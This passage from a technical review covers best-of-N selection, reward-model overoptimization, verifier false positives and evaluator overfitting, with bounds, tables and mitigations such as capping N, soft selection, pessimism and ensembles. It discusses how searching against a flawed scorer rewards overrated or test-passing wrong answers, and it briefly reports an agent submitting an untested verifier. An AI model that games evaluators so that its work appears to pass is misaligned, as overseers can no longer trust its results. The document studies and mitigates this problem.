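All thirteen reward models in the PPE data date from 2024 or earlier, and models such as GPT-4o mini wrote the programs. The MATH-500 experiment included three newer reward models from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series. None of the three showed a supported decline up to N = 256, either on MATH-500 or on the easier grade-school set GSM8K, even when they scored answers without the question.

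Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a different result. They plotted accuracy on GSM8K for three reward models, including the two smallest from the same Skywork series, and with all three, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. Gui and colleagues had also tested one of those two, built on Llama-3.2-1B. In their test, its accuracy peaked at N = 12 and then fell by 0.7 points, a change small enough to be chance. Yu and colleagues used a weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to write the answers and went up to N = 512, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Newer training has not clearly removed the problem in small reward models, and neither experiment tested large developers' private evaluators.

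### A bound on the loss

The experiments don't show how large N can safely be for an evaluator of a given accuracy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, address this with a worst-case bound. They compare best-of-N with a better way of answering the same question, called the comparator, such as returning one of the base model's correct answers at random. The shortfall is the comparator's average true quality minus that of best-of-N.

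The bound depends on the reward model's error, ε, and a coverage coefficient, C, both of which vary by question. ε² is the average squared difference between score and true quality over ordinary samples. C measures how far the comparator is from what the base model usually writes. It is the ratio of the comparator's probability of giving an answer to the base model's, averaged over the comparator's answers. If the base model is right 5% of the time and the comparator samples only from those right answers, every ratio is 1/0.05, so C = 20.

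With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and N above a multiple of C log(1/ε), the shortfall is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε) / N + √(N ε²).

The term with N in the denominator accounts for the loss from searching too little. When good answers are rare, a small sample may contain none. Each doubling of N halves this term in the bound.

The square-root term comes from errors in the reward model's scores. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. If the average squared error over ordinary samples is ε², the average over selected answers can therefore be as high as Nε², and taking the square root converts this to an error in quality. In the worst case, the reward model's errors are mostly on rare answers that it overrates, and sampling more answers finds more of them.

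If we drop the constant and the logarithm and take C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at N ≈ 250, where it is about 0.24. At N = 10,000, the search term is almost zero, but the error term has reached 1, the whole quality scale. This example illustrates the tradeoff but can't be used to set N, because the omitted factors matter.

Better reward models help best-of-N less than they help the best possible selection method. Cutting ε by a factor of ten, and adjusting N to suit, reduces best-of-N's bound by a factor of only about 4.6, because the bound shrinks as ε^(2/3). The best possible method has a bound proportional to √(Cε²), which falls by a factor of ten. This weakness of best-of-N is real, because Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of N brings its shortfall below roughly ε^(2/3), and that in others the shortfall does grow with the square root of N.

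The loss is smaller on questions with right-or-wrong answers. If the comparator picks among the base model's correct answers, it raises the probability of each by the same factor. The loss from limited search then falls exponentially with N, and a well-chosen N gets close to the best possible bound. The loss is larger on questions where quality varies by degree and the comparator concentrates on a few exceptional answers.

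### Average quality or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the verdict on best-of-n depends on measuring the wrong thing. In chat or creative writing, we can observe which of two answers people prefer, but not a numerical true quality. Sriraman and Block therefore judge a method by its win rate, the chance that its answer is better than a fresh answer from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. Block is also an author of the two papers by Huang and Yu.

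They change the measure of evaluator error to match. Doubling every score leaves best-of-N's choice unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error, so squared error is a poor guide to what best-of-N will do. Their alternative, ε_pw, is the rate at which the reward model and true quality disagree about two random answers. The shortfall in win rate is then at most a constant times

N ε_pw log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

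E_M is the share of the comparator's probability that cannot be matched even by making every base-model answer up to M times as likely. In the example with a 5% success rate, it is zero once M reaches 20. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method restricted to sampling and scoring can guarantee an improvement on this result, apart from the logarithm, so a well-tuned best-of-N is essentially optimal for win rate.

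The two results are consistent because win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another. Moving from the 99th percentile of true quality to the 99.9th raises the win rate by 0.9 percentage points, whether the better answer is slightly clearer or contains a cure for a disease. The cases that make best-of-N look poor on average quality depend on rare answers of very high value, which win rate gives little weight. Win rate also counts a dangerous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly dull one.

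For right-or-wrong questions, it makes no difference whether the goal is win rate or average quality, because win rate is then one half plus half the gain in accuracy. For choosing between chat replies, win rate seems the natural goal. Average quality is better where a single bad output can do great damage or a single good one is worth a great deal.

Neither bound is very useful with an ordinary evaluator. If a reward model gets a quarter of random pairs wrong, ε_pw = 0.25, and with a constant of 1 the error term already exceeds 1 at N = 3. Sriraman and Block recommend best-of-N with a tuned N, but the right N depends on quantities the user does not know.

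### Capping N, or softening the choice

The most direct way to find a safe N is to measure accuracy on questions with known answers. Gui and colleagues tested a simple rule on the PPE data. They used half the questions to check whether the four top-scoring answers were right less often than the average answer. If so, they picked the best N from a short list between 1 and 32, and otherwise they left N at 32. They then used the other half to test whether the cap helped.

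Across all 65 pairings, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 points over always using N = 32. Almost all of that gain came from the six bad pairings, where accuracy rose by 9.2 points. For four of those six, the best N was 1, so the cap effectively switched the reward model off. The rule adds no computation when the system answers a question, and it can reduce the number of samples. But the developer needs marked answers for the same task, generator and reward model, and finding no loss up to N = 32 does not show that a larger N is safe.

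Soft best-of-N keeps all the candidates but selects less greedily. Khalaf and colleagues describe a version that returns candidate i with probability

e^(λr_i) / Σ_j e^(λr_j),

where r_i is its score and λ sets how strongly the choice favors high scores. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 2 and scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the chances are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Unlike best-of-N, this rule depends on the scale of the scores, so a λ tuned for one reward model means little for another. Replacing each score with its rank, as a fraction from 0 to 1, avoids this.

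In the earlier constructed example, the top 1% of scores belong mostly to bad answers, and best-of-64 has a quality of 0.515. Soft selection by rank with λ = 4, drawing from a very large pool, returns an answer from that top 1% only about 4% of the time, and average quality is 0.74. However, it also sometimes returns a poor answer from the bottom half. On the PPE data, Gui and colleagues found that soft selection by rank did about as well as the cap, gaining 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six bad pairings.

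HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses the setting. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. For best-of-N it looks for the N at which average quality stops changing, which is where

∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) (1/N + log u) du = 0.

Q(u) is again the average quality at score quantile u. The bracket is positive for winners near the very top of the ranking and negative for lower ones, so the integral is positive as long as shifting weight upwards still improves quality. For soft best-of-N, the user fixes N and HedgeTune finds λ. In Khalaf and colleagues' demonstration, HedgeTune located the peak for both rules. However, it assumes a single turning point, and if there are several it could return a trough or the lower of two peaks. Comparing accuracy at a few other settings on the same data would reveal such an error.

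Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of candidates to one plus a Poisson random variable with mean μ. Adjusting μ, its only parameter, gives almost the best trade-off between average proxy score and KL divergence, within 0.007 nats of the optimum when scores are uniform. The method still offers no protection if the proxy is wrong, and μ needs the same tuning as N.

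### Limiting how much selection can favor an answer

In best-of-N, raising N produces better candidates, but it also increases how far selection can favor an overrated answer. Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism that controls these two effects separately.

1. Sample N candidates and score them.
2. Choose a strength β and find the threshold t at which the weights max(0, (r − t)/β) average exactly 1 over the candidates, where r is a candidate's score.
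3. Go through a fresh batch of candidates one by one. Accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose four candidates score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β = 0.2. The threshold t is then 0.4, and the weights are 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The method makes answers like the top one 2.5 times as likely as before and never returns answers like the last. Sampling more candidates improves the estimate of t, but no answer's weight can exceed (1 − t)/β, which is 3 here, whereas best-of-N has no such limit.

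The weights maximize the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of change that penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. A KL penalty would make the weights grow exponentially with the score. With β = 0.1, it could then require on the order of e^10, or about 22,000, samples, compared with roughly ten for the chi-squared version, before logarithmic factors.

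The method achieves the best possible bound on average quality with the right β, but that β depends on C and ε, which nobody knows in advance. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N, so the user can tune β once and then use whatever compute is available. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with the small model Phi-3-Mini, three sets of questions and four reward models. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, with best-of-N at 8,192 samples and pessimism at its best β.

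| Reward model | GSM8K: pessimism / best-of-N | MMLU: pessimism / best-of-N | MATH: pessimism / best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism beat best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors pessimism because they tuned its β but left N at 8,192. Pessimism helped most clearly on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where it prevented the loss. With Llama-RM, best-of-N did just as well. Sriraman and Block read these experiments as showing that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly matches or beats pessimism, in accuracy or in the number of samples it needs.

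A simpler rule samples N candidates, keeps the top N/M by score, and returns one of those at random. For example, with N = 1,000 and M = 20, the system picks at random among the best 50. M limits how much selection can favor any answer, and raising N no longer weakens the guarantee. For win rate, the rule matches the bound for tuned best-of-N, while the chi-squared rule can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor, even with its best β.

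How well the rule works still depends on M. In the constructed example, choosing from the top half of a very large pool gives an average quality of 0.788, higher than best-of-N reaches at any N. With M = 64, nearly two thirds of the surviving candidates are overrated, and quality falls to 0.416, below even best-of-64. Drawing more samples does not make up for a badly chosen M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice unless a steady result at large N is essential.

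### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The rules so far treat two answers with the same score alike. Caution, the method of Yu and colleagues, lowers the score of answers that look unusual, because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it saw in training.

To detect strange answers, Yu and colleagues train a small network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. Its predictions tend to be accurate for familiar answers and poor for strange ones. The system subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each candidate's reward score and returns the candidate with the highest result. Training needs typical questions but no marked answers, and checking a candidate takes about as much compute as scoring it.

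The network was trained on GSM8K questions and tested on GSM8K and two harder sets, with OASST as the reward model. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

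Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. On the harder sets, the system did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model's scores were badly wrong there. It also means we can learn little from those results about how to combine a penalty with a useful score.

Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top choice was a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format, while selection with caution picked a short, correct one that followed it. The network was trained on answers to questions with the same format, so it could detect departures from it. Caution might also reject a correct solution because its method is unfamiliar, and on hard problems those solutions may be the most worth finding.

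The results depend on the size of the network and the weight on the penalty. A larger network predicted the representations more accurately but was worse at spotting bad answers, apparently because it could predict the strange ones too. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% at a weight of 0.8, where a weight of 1 means ignoring the score. The best weight varies with the task and the reward model, so choosing it well still requires some answers labelled as correct or incorrect.

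### Reading the scores, or adding more scorers

Best-of-Tails (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adapts the selection rule to the shape of the score distribution. It estimates how heavy the upper tail is with the Hill estimator, a standard statistic based on the largest values in a sample, and uses the estimate to choose a rule somewhere between greedy and pessimistic selection. The method needs normalized scores but no marked answers, so a system could use it on questions nobody has graded.

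The weakness of Best-of-Tails is that right answers as well as wrong ones can produce a heavy tail of scores. In the PPE data, Gui and colleagues found that a simple measure of the spread of the top scores did worse than chance at predicting where a cap on N would help (AUC 0.355). Best-of-Tails uses the Hill estimator instead and requires a normalization that the PPE scores lacked, so the result is stronger evidence against the general idea of relying on the tail of scores than against Best-of-Tails.

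In an ensemble, several reward models score every candidate. A cautious selection rule ranks candidates by the lowest score each receives, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A bad answer then wins only if all the models overrate it. If five models each independently overrated one bad answer in a hundred, all five would overrate only one in ten billion. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues had done, and found that they almost eliminated the decline in best-of-N.

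Real reward models are far from independent. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in their final training. Even in the more varied ensembles, members shared errors that selection could exploit. Scoring with five models takes about five times as much compute as scoring with one, and pretraining them separately takes far more. An ensemble can run without marked answers, but the developer needs them to tell whether its members agree because an answer is good or because they make the same mistake.

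## Wrong answers that pass the check

A pass/fail verifier, such as a set of unit tests, gives no graded scores for ranking candidates, so the usual procedure is to sample until one passes and return it. A wrong candidate that passes is a false positive, and the verifier's output for it is the same as for a correct one.

### The accuracy ceiling

Let p be the chance that a single sample is correct, T the rate at which correct answers pass, and F the rate at which wrong answers pass. An attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability pT and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)F. Otherwise the verifier rejects the candidate and the system tries again. Each attempt is a fresh draw, so earlier rejections don't change these probabilities, and the answer that finally passes is correct with probability

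pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

The ceiling does not depend on the number of attempts. If the system can make at most N attempts, its chance of returning a correct answer is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pT + (1 − p)F is the chance that one attempt passes. More attempts therefore raise the chance that some answer passes without changing the chance that a passing answer is correct.

In the earlier example, a model that is right 5% of the time reaches coverage of 0.99 in a hundred attempts. If its verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects 90% of wrong ones, the ceiling on accuracy is only 34%, because the model produces 19 wrong answers for every correct one. To raise the ceiling to 90%, the verifier would have to accept correct answers at 171 times the rate of wrong ones. For a model that is right half the time, nine times the rate would be enough.

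Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the formula with N also holds when a system draws all N candidates at once and picks at random among those that pass. False positives matter little at small N, since they can lower the success rate by at most N × F compared with a verifier that makes none. With F at 0.1% and ten attempts, the success rate drops by at most one percentage point. On a single question, accuracy never falls as N grows, so this failure is not reward hacking by selection.

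### Why later attempts are less reliable

When questions vary in difficulty, answers that pass on a later attempt are more often wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is the founding study of this effect. It includes a simple model with figures taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The language model solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, this gives the following results.

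| Attempt | Tasks still open | Hard tasks among them | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 42% | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| 2 | 331 | 83% | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| 3 | 184 | 97% | 28 | 39 | 58% |
| 4 | 117 | over 99% | 16 | 25 | 62% |

The tests are equally strict on every attempt, but most easy tasks are finished after the first attempt. On the hard tasks that remain, the model writes many more wrong programs than correct ones.

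If a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the second attempt gains 24 points in this example and the third loses 11, so the system should stop after two attempts. If a wrong program loses two points, the system should stop after one attempt, and if it loses more than about five, the system should not try at all. These limits apply even with unlimited compute, and they exist only because the tasks differ in difficulty. If every task had the same p, T and F, each further attempt would have the same expected value as the first, so the system should either continue until a program passed or never start.

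### The HumanEval experiments

To measure false positives, Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the much larger test set of HumanEval+ as the ground truth. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model. They also ran the experiment on MBPP and its extended version, MBPP+, with 50 programs per task.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. As a result, several weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. One incorrect program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded fractions down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

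Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a reward of 1 to a correct program, a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 to a wrong one, and neither if no program passed. They shuffled each task's 200 samples 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit on the number of attempts. The best limit was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was at most 5 for all four models plotted, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and with high enough penalties it was zero attempts.

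But the best limit on attempts varied a lot between models. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of false positives rose much more slowly with the number of attempts than for Llama 3.1 70B, so at low costs many more attempts were worthwhile. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests might help more than changing the limit.

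Iyengar reanalyzed the HumanEval samples and measured F, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. Across 17 models, F rises with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This pattern looks opposite to the one Stroebl and colleagues found because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes fewer of them. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and has an F of 1.5%, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 87% of the time and has an F of 31%, about 4% are wrong.

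### Larger test suites and generated tests

Both analyses cover models only up to GPT-4o and use small, human-written test sets. Wrong solutions also pass larger test sets. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) submitted model-written solutions to the programming site LeetCode after they had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. The ceiling formula predicts this rise with difficulty when p falls.

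The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited existing agent benchmarks and discarded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

A developer with a new problem often has no tests and asks a language model to write them. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found that the share of unusable tests ranged from 13.4% with GPT-5.4 to 65.3% with Qwen3-Coder-30B. About 16% of the unusable tests expected the wrong output. Such a test rejects correct programs, which lowers T, and can favor programs that make the same mistake.

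Generated tests may also fail to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a small model wrote up to 500 programs per task. On BigCodeBench, correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the generated tests, so no selection rule based only on those tests could have separated them.

*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the programs and the tests share a misunderstanding. The researchers added a misleading sentence to each task description, without changing the task itself, and gave that description to the models writing the programs and the tests. With 64 candidates, accuracy after selection fell by 4 to 14 points in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the share of tasks where the system returned a wrong program despite having a correct candidate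 rose from 4.7% to 12.0%.

The misleading sentence made models less likely to write tests that would contradict it. Adding more tests based on the same misreading helped little. The system missed fewer correct programs when the researchers removed the sentence from only the test writer's instructions and kept the same candidate programs. A developer can get a similar benefit by basing tests on something the program writer has not interpreted, such as the original specification or real input data.

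### How strict the check should be

Many verifiers produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold for passing. Raising the threshold lowers both F and T. The ROC curve plots T against F for every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the verifier accepts nothing, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given question, the model's accuracy p and the verifier's ROC curve completely determine how well selection works. They study rejection sampling, which draws candidates until one scores above the threshold. Its accuracy is the ceiling formula at the chosen point on the curve, and the average number of samples it needs is

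1 / (pT + (1 − p)F).

A stricter threshold therefore requires more samples. It improves accuracy only if it raises the ratio T/F, because halving both rates doubles the number of samples needed and leaves accuracy unchanged. If the curve starts at the origin with slope T′, the best accuracy approaches pT′ / (pT′ + 1 − p) as the number of samples allowed grows without limit.

Best-of-N approaches the same limit but usually needs more samples to reach a given accuracy, because it always draws N candidates while rejection sampling stops at the first one that passes the check. If p = 0.2 and the verifier is perfect, rejection sampling is always right and needs five samples on average, whereas best-of-5 is right only 67% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples whenever the ROC curve is concave,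 meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. With such a curve, a higher score is also never weaker evidence of a right answer, so accuracy never falls as compute grows.

In experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers and larger Qwen3 models scored them. Rejection sampling did better than best-of-N at small budgets, but best-of-N caught up at larger ones. Best-of-N still has practical advantages, because the developer knows in advance how much compute it will use and can run all the candidates in parallel.

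Here too, results at small budgets do not predict results at large ones. A small budget requires a lenient threshold, where accuracy depends on the top right of the verifier's ROC curve, while a larger budget allows a strict threshold, where it depends on the bottom left. Consider two verifiers for a question that the model answers correctly in 20% of samples. At one threshold, both verifiers accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, which gives 50% accuracy and takes about three samples on average. Their ROC curves are both concave and are identical at every more lenient threshold, so no test with a budget of three samples could tell them apart. At stricter thresholds, the first verifier loses correct and wrong answers in equal proportion, so its accuracy stays at 50% however much compute it gets. The second can reject every wrong answer and still accept 60% of correct ones, so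 it reaches 100% accuracy with an average of about eight samples.

Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version of this on grade-school problems. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as verifiers at low compute, but their performance diverged as compute increased.

### Checking the same answer again

Unit tests give the same result each time unless the program or the tests behave randomly, but a language-model judge can change its verdict between calls. A system can therefore call the judge several times and take the majority verdict. As with an ensemble of reward models, shared errors can limit the gain, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer once is likely to accept it again.

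Iyengar gives an example in which repeated checks do harm. The model is right 40% of the time. Judges always accept 90% of correct answers and always reject the other 10%, so T stays at 0.9 however many calls the system makes. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and pass a single call 75% of the time, while the other 40% pass only 5% of the time. With one call, F is 0.47 and the ceiling is 0.561. As the number of calls grows, the majority vote accepts nearly every convincing wrong answer and rejects nearly all the others, so F approaches 0.6 and the ceiling falls toward 0.500. With nine calls, the ceiling is already about 0.51.

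A rise in F does not by itself make repetition harmful, because T may rise too. In another version of the example, each call accepts a correct answer with probability 0.6. A large majority then accepts every correct answer, and the ceiling rises from 0.460 to 0.526. In general, k calls lower the ceiling exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1,

where the subscript is the number of calls.

Iyengar tested this on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, sending each call to one of eight judges at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised F from 50.7% to 53.4% and T from 93.1% to 95.5%. Final accuracy changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so calling more judges could not help much. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut F by a quarter and raised T by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points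 with 4 candidates and by 4.8 with 64.

### Dividing compute between sampling and checking

Every extra check uses compute that could have generated another candidate. The right balance depends on the model, the task and the verifier, so Iyengar recommends measuring it on a small set of questions with known answers. The method, SPLIT, estimates how much difficulty varies between questions, how often the verifier is wrong, and how strongly repeated verdicts agree. It then predicts the success rate of each combination of models, sample counts and checks that fits the compute budget, and chooses the best.

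The table shows how far three strategies fell short of the best split in hindsight when a judge call uses as much of the budget as a candidate. The shortfalls are in percentage points, averaged over budgets.

| Strategy | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| One judge call per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Always making nine calls left too little budget for candidates, so it was the worst strategy even on GPQA, where extra calls improved accuracy.

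How strict a verifier should be also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of issues with one attempt. Filtering those attempts through a language-model verifier cut the rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

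If the verifier only accepts or rejects, sampling should stop at the first candidate that passes, since later ones would be no more likely to be right. On programming-contest problems, stopping there saved 5 to 25% of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 points.

That last result depends on treating a wrong program and no program as equally bad. The saved attempts go to the hardest problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Wrong programs rarely passed the contest tests, but if the tests were weaker and mistakes did more harm, returning no program could be better. Like a cap on N, the split needs measuring again whenever the generator changes.

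### Verifiers that reject everything

The ceiling formula suggests that rejecting correct answers is a smaller problem than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier rejects half the correct candidates at random, the system can compensate by drawing more samples. Stroebl and colleagues noted that more samples don't help if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a question, but they did not know whether that happened in practice.

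Yin and colleagues found that wrong answers often pass when language models write the verifiers. They gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 agent tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a software bug, and asked for a program that would accept any valid solution and reject invalid ones. They then ran each program on hidden examples of both.

| Model writing the verifier | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
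|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Most wrongful rejections (88 to 96% in the records for nine of the models) came from verifiers that rejected every example for their task. In a separate batch by GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything, so sampling until something passed would never have ended on about a third of the tasks.

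Verifiers that reject everything also make the average F misleadingly low, because they never accept a wrong answer. If a third of the verifiers do this, an average F of 5.4% means about 8% on the tasks where anything can pass. Even the 8% figure cannot be used directly in the ceiling formula, because the researchers constructed the invalid solutions and a real generator may make different mistakes.

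In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, which was missing from the verifier's list of permitted tools. The agent had tried to test the verifier on a solution it expected to pass, but it had used up its test runs and submitted the verifier anyway. In other cases, the agent's own test solution passed only because it made the same unnecessary assumption as the verifier.

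Yin and colleagues suggest confirming that a known correct solution passes, then changing details of it that the task leaves open and checking that it still passes. They did not measure how much this would help. A developer should also treat a long run of rejections as a possible sign of a fault in the verifier, which more samples cannot fix.

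## Evaluator overfitting in repeated search and revision

After a failure, many systems show the model the failed tests, the score or the judge's comments and ask for a better version, instead of drawing a fresh candidate. The evaluator then influences what the candidates contain as well as which one is chosen, so later candidates can increasingly fit its quirks. Evaluator overfitting occurs when repeated search or revision raises the score from one evaluator without a matching gain on a fresh evaluator, one that played no part in the search.

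Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a system has no information about the answers. If it fills in 100 answer sheets at random and keeps the best, that sheet will get about 62 or 63 right. If it starts with one random sheet, changes each answer in turn and keeps only the changes that raise the score, it will get all 100 right after about the same number of scorings. The second method scores higher because it uses each score to decide whether to keep the latest change, while the first uses the scores only once, to pick a sheet. On new questions, either method would get about half right.

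Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same distinction between one-shot selection and repeated adaptation to a fixed evaluator. Best-of-N is one-shot selection because scores don't influence how candidates are generated, so later candidates fit the evaluator no better than earlier ones. It becomes repeated adaptation if a developer keeps adjusting the prompt or the selection rule against the same evaluator, because the adjustments carry information from one round to the next.

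When a model revises a program until its visible tests pass, it is clearly adapting to those tests. It may fix the underlying bug, or it may only handle the particular inputs that failed. Both versions pass, so telling them apart requires new tests. The accuracy ceiling for fresh draws also no longer applies, because a wrong program's chance of passing can rise with each revision.

When a model revises an essay to raise the score it gives itself, improvement is harder to check because there is no answer key. The model may also misread the instructions in the same way when it writes and when it grades, so the score can rise even if its feedback doesn't improve the essay. Someone outside the loop has to judge whether the essay got better.

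### Search that discards every good path

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using two small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The search kept b partial solutions at a time. The model wrote eight possible next steps for each, a trained scorer ranked the results, and the system kept the best b. This repeated until there were b complete solutions. One scorer was an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. The other was a process reward model, which judges whether each step is correct.

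With only one complete solution, search had higher coverage than repeated sampling, by over 20 points on GSM8K with the process reward model. But repeated sampling improved faster and overtook search between 4 and 16 solutions in the cases the paper describes. At 32 solutions, search trailed by roughly 5 to 30 points, depending on the scorer and the benchmark. The table gives the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH.

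| Difficulty level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The comparison is based on the number of complete solutions, not the amount of compute. Search generates about eight steps for every one it keeps, so part of its early lead comes from using more compute. It later falls behind despite using more.

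Yu and colleagues examined the problems that search with the value model failed to solve. They completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89% of the failures, the generator had written valid partial solutions, but the value model ranked them all too low for the search to keep. In the rest, the generator failed to write any valid continuation at some step.

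These mistakes compound because this kind of search cannot return to paths it has discarded. If each of ten rankings keeps at least one valid path 95% of the time, only about 60% of searches still have one at the end. The scorer's mistakes did more harm on unfamiliar problems. When training left out Level 5 problems, search with the value model trailed on them by 32.8 points instead of 23.9.

The experiment shows that scores can misdirect a search, but fully establishing overfitting would also require showing that the scores rose without a matching gain. The experiment also measured coverage, not the accuracy of a returned answer. If the same scorer had to pick one of the 32 solutions, repeated sampling could lose some of its lead. Larger scorers might also make fewer mistakes, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

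In an experiment on partial solutions, soft selection, as in soft best-of-N, raised the rate at which a valid path survived a ranking by 1.6 to 11.8 points. These gains are for single rankings, and the experiment did not measure how much they would improve a full search.

### Agents that choose by validation score

Machine-learning agents provide a more direct test because their tasks come with separate test data. An agent writes a program to train a model, checks the model's score on validation data, then revises the program and repeats. MLE-bench takes such tasks from machine-learning competitions on Kaggle and grades the final submission on data the agent never sees.

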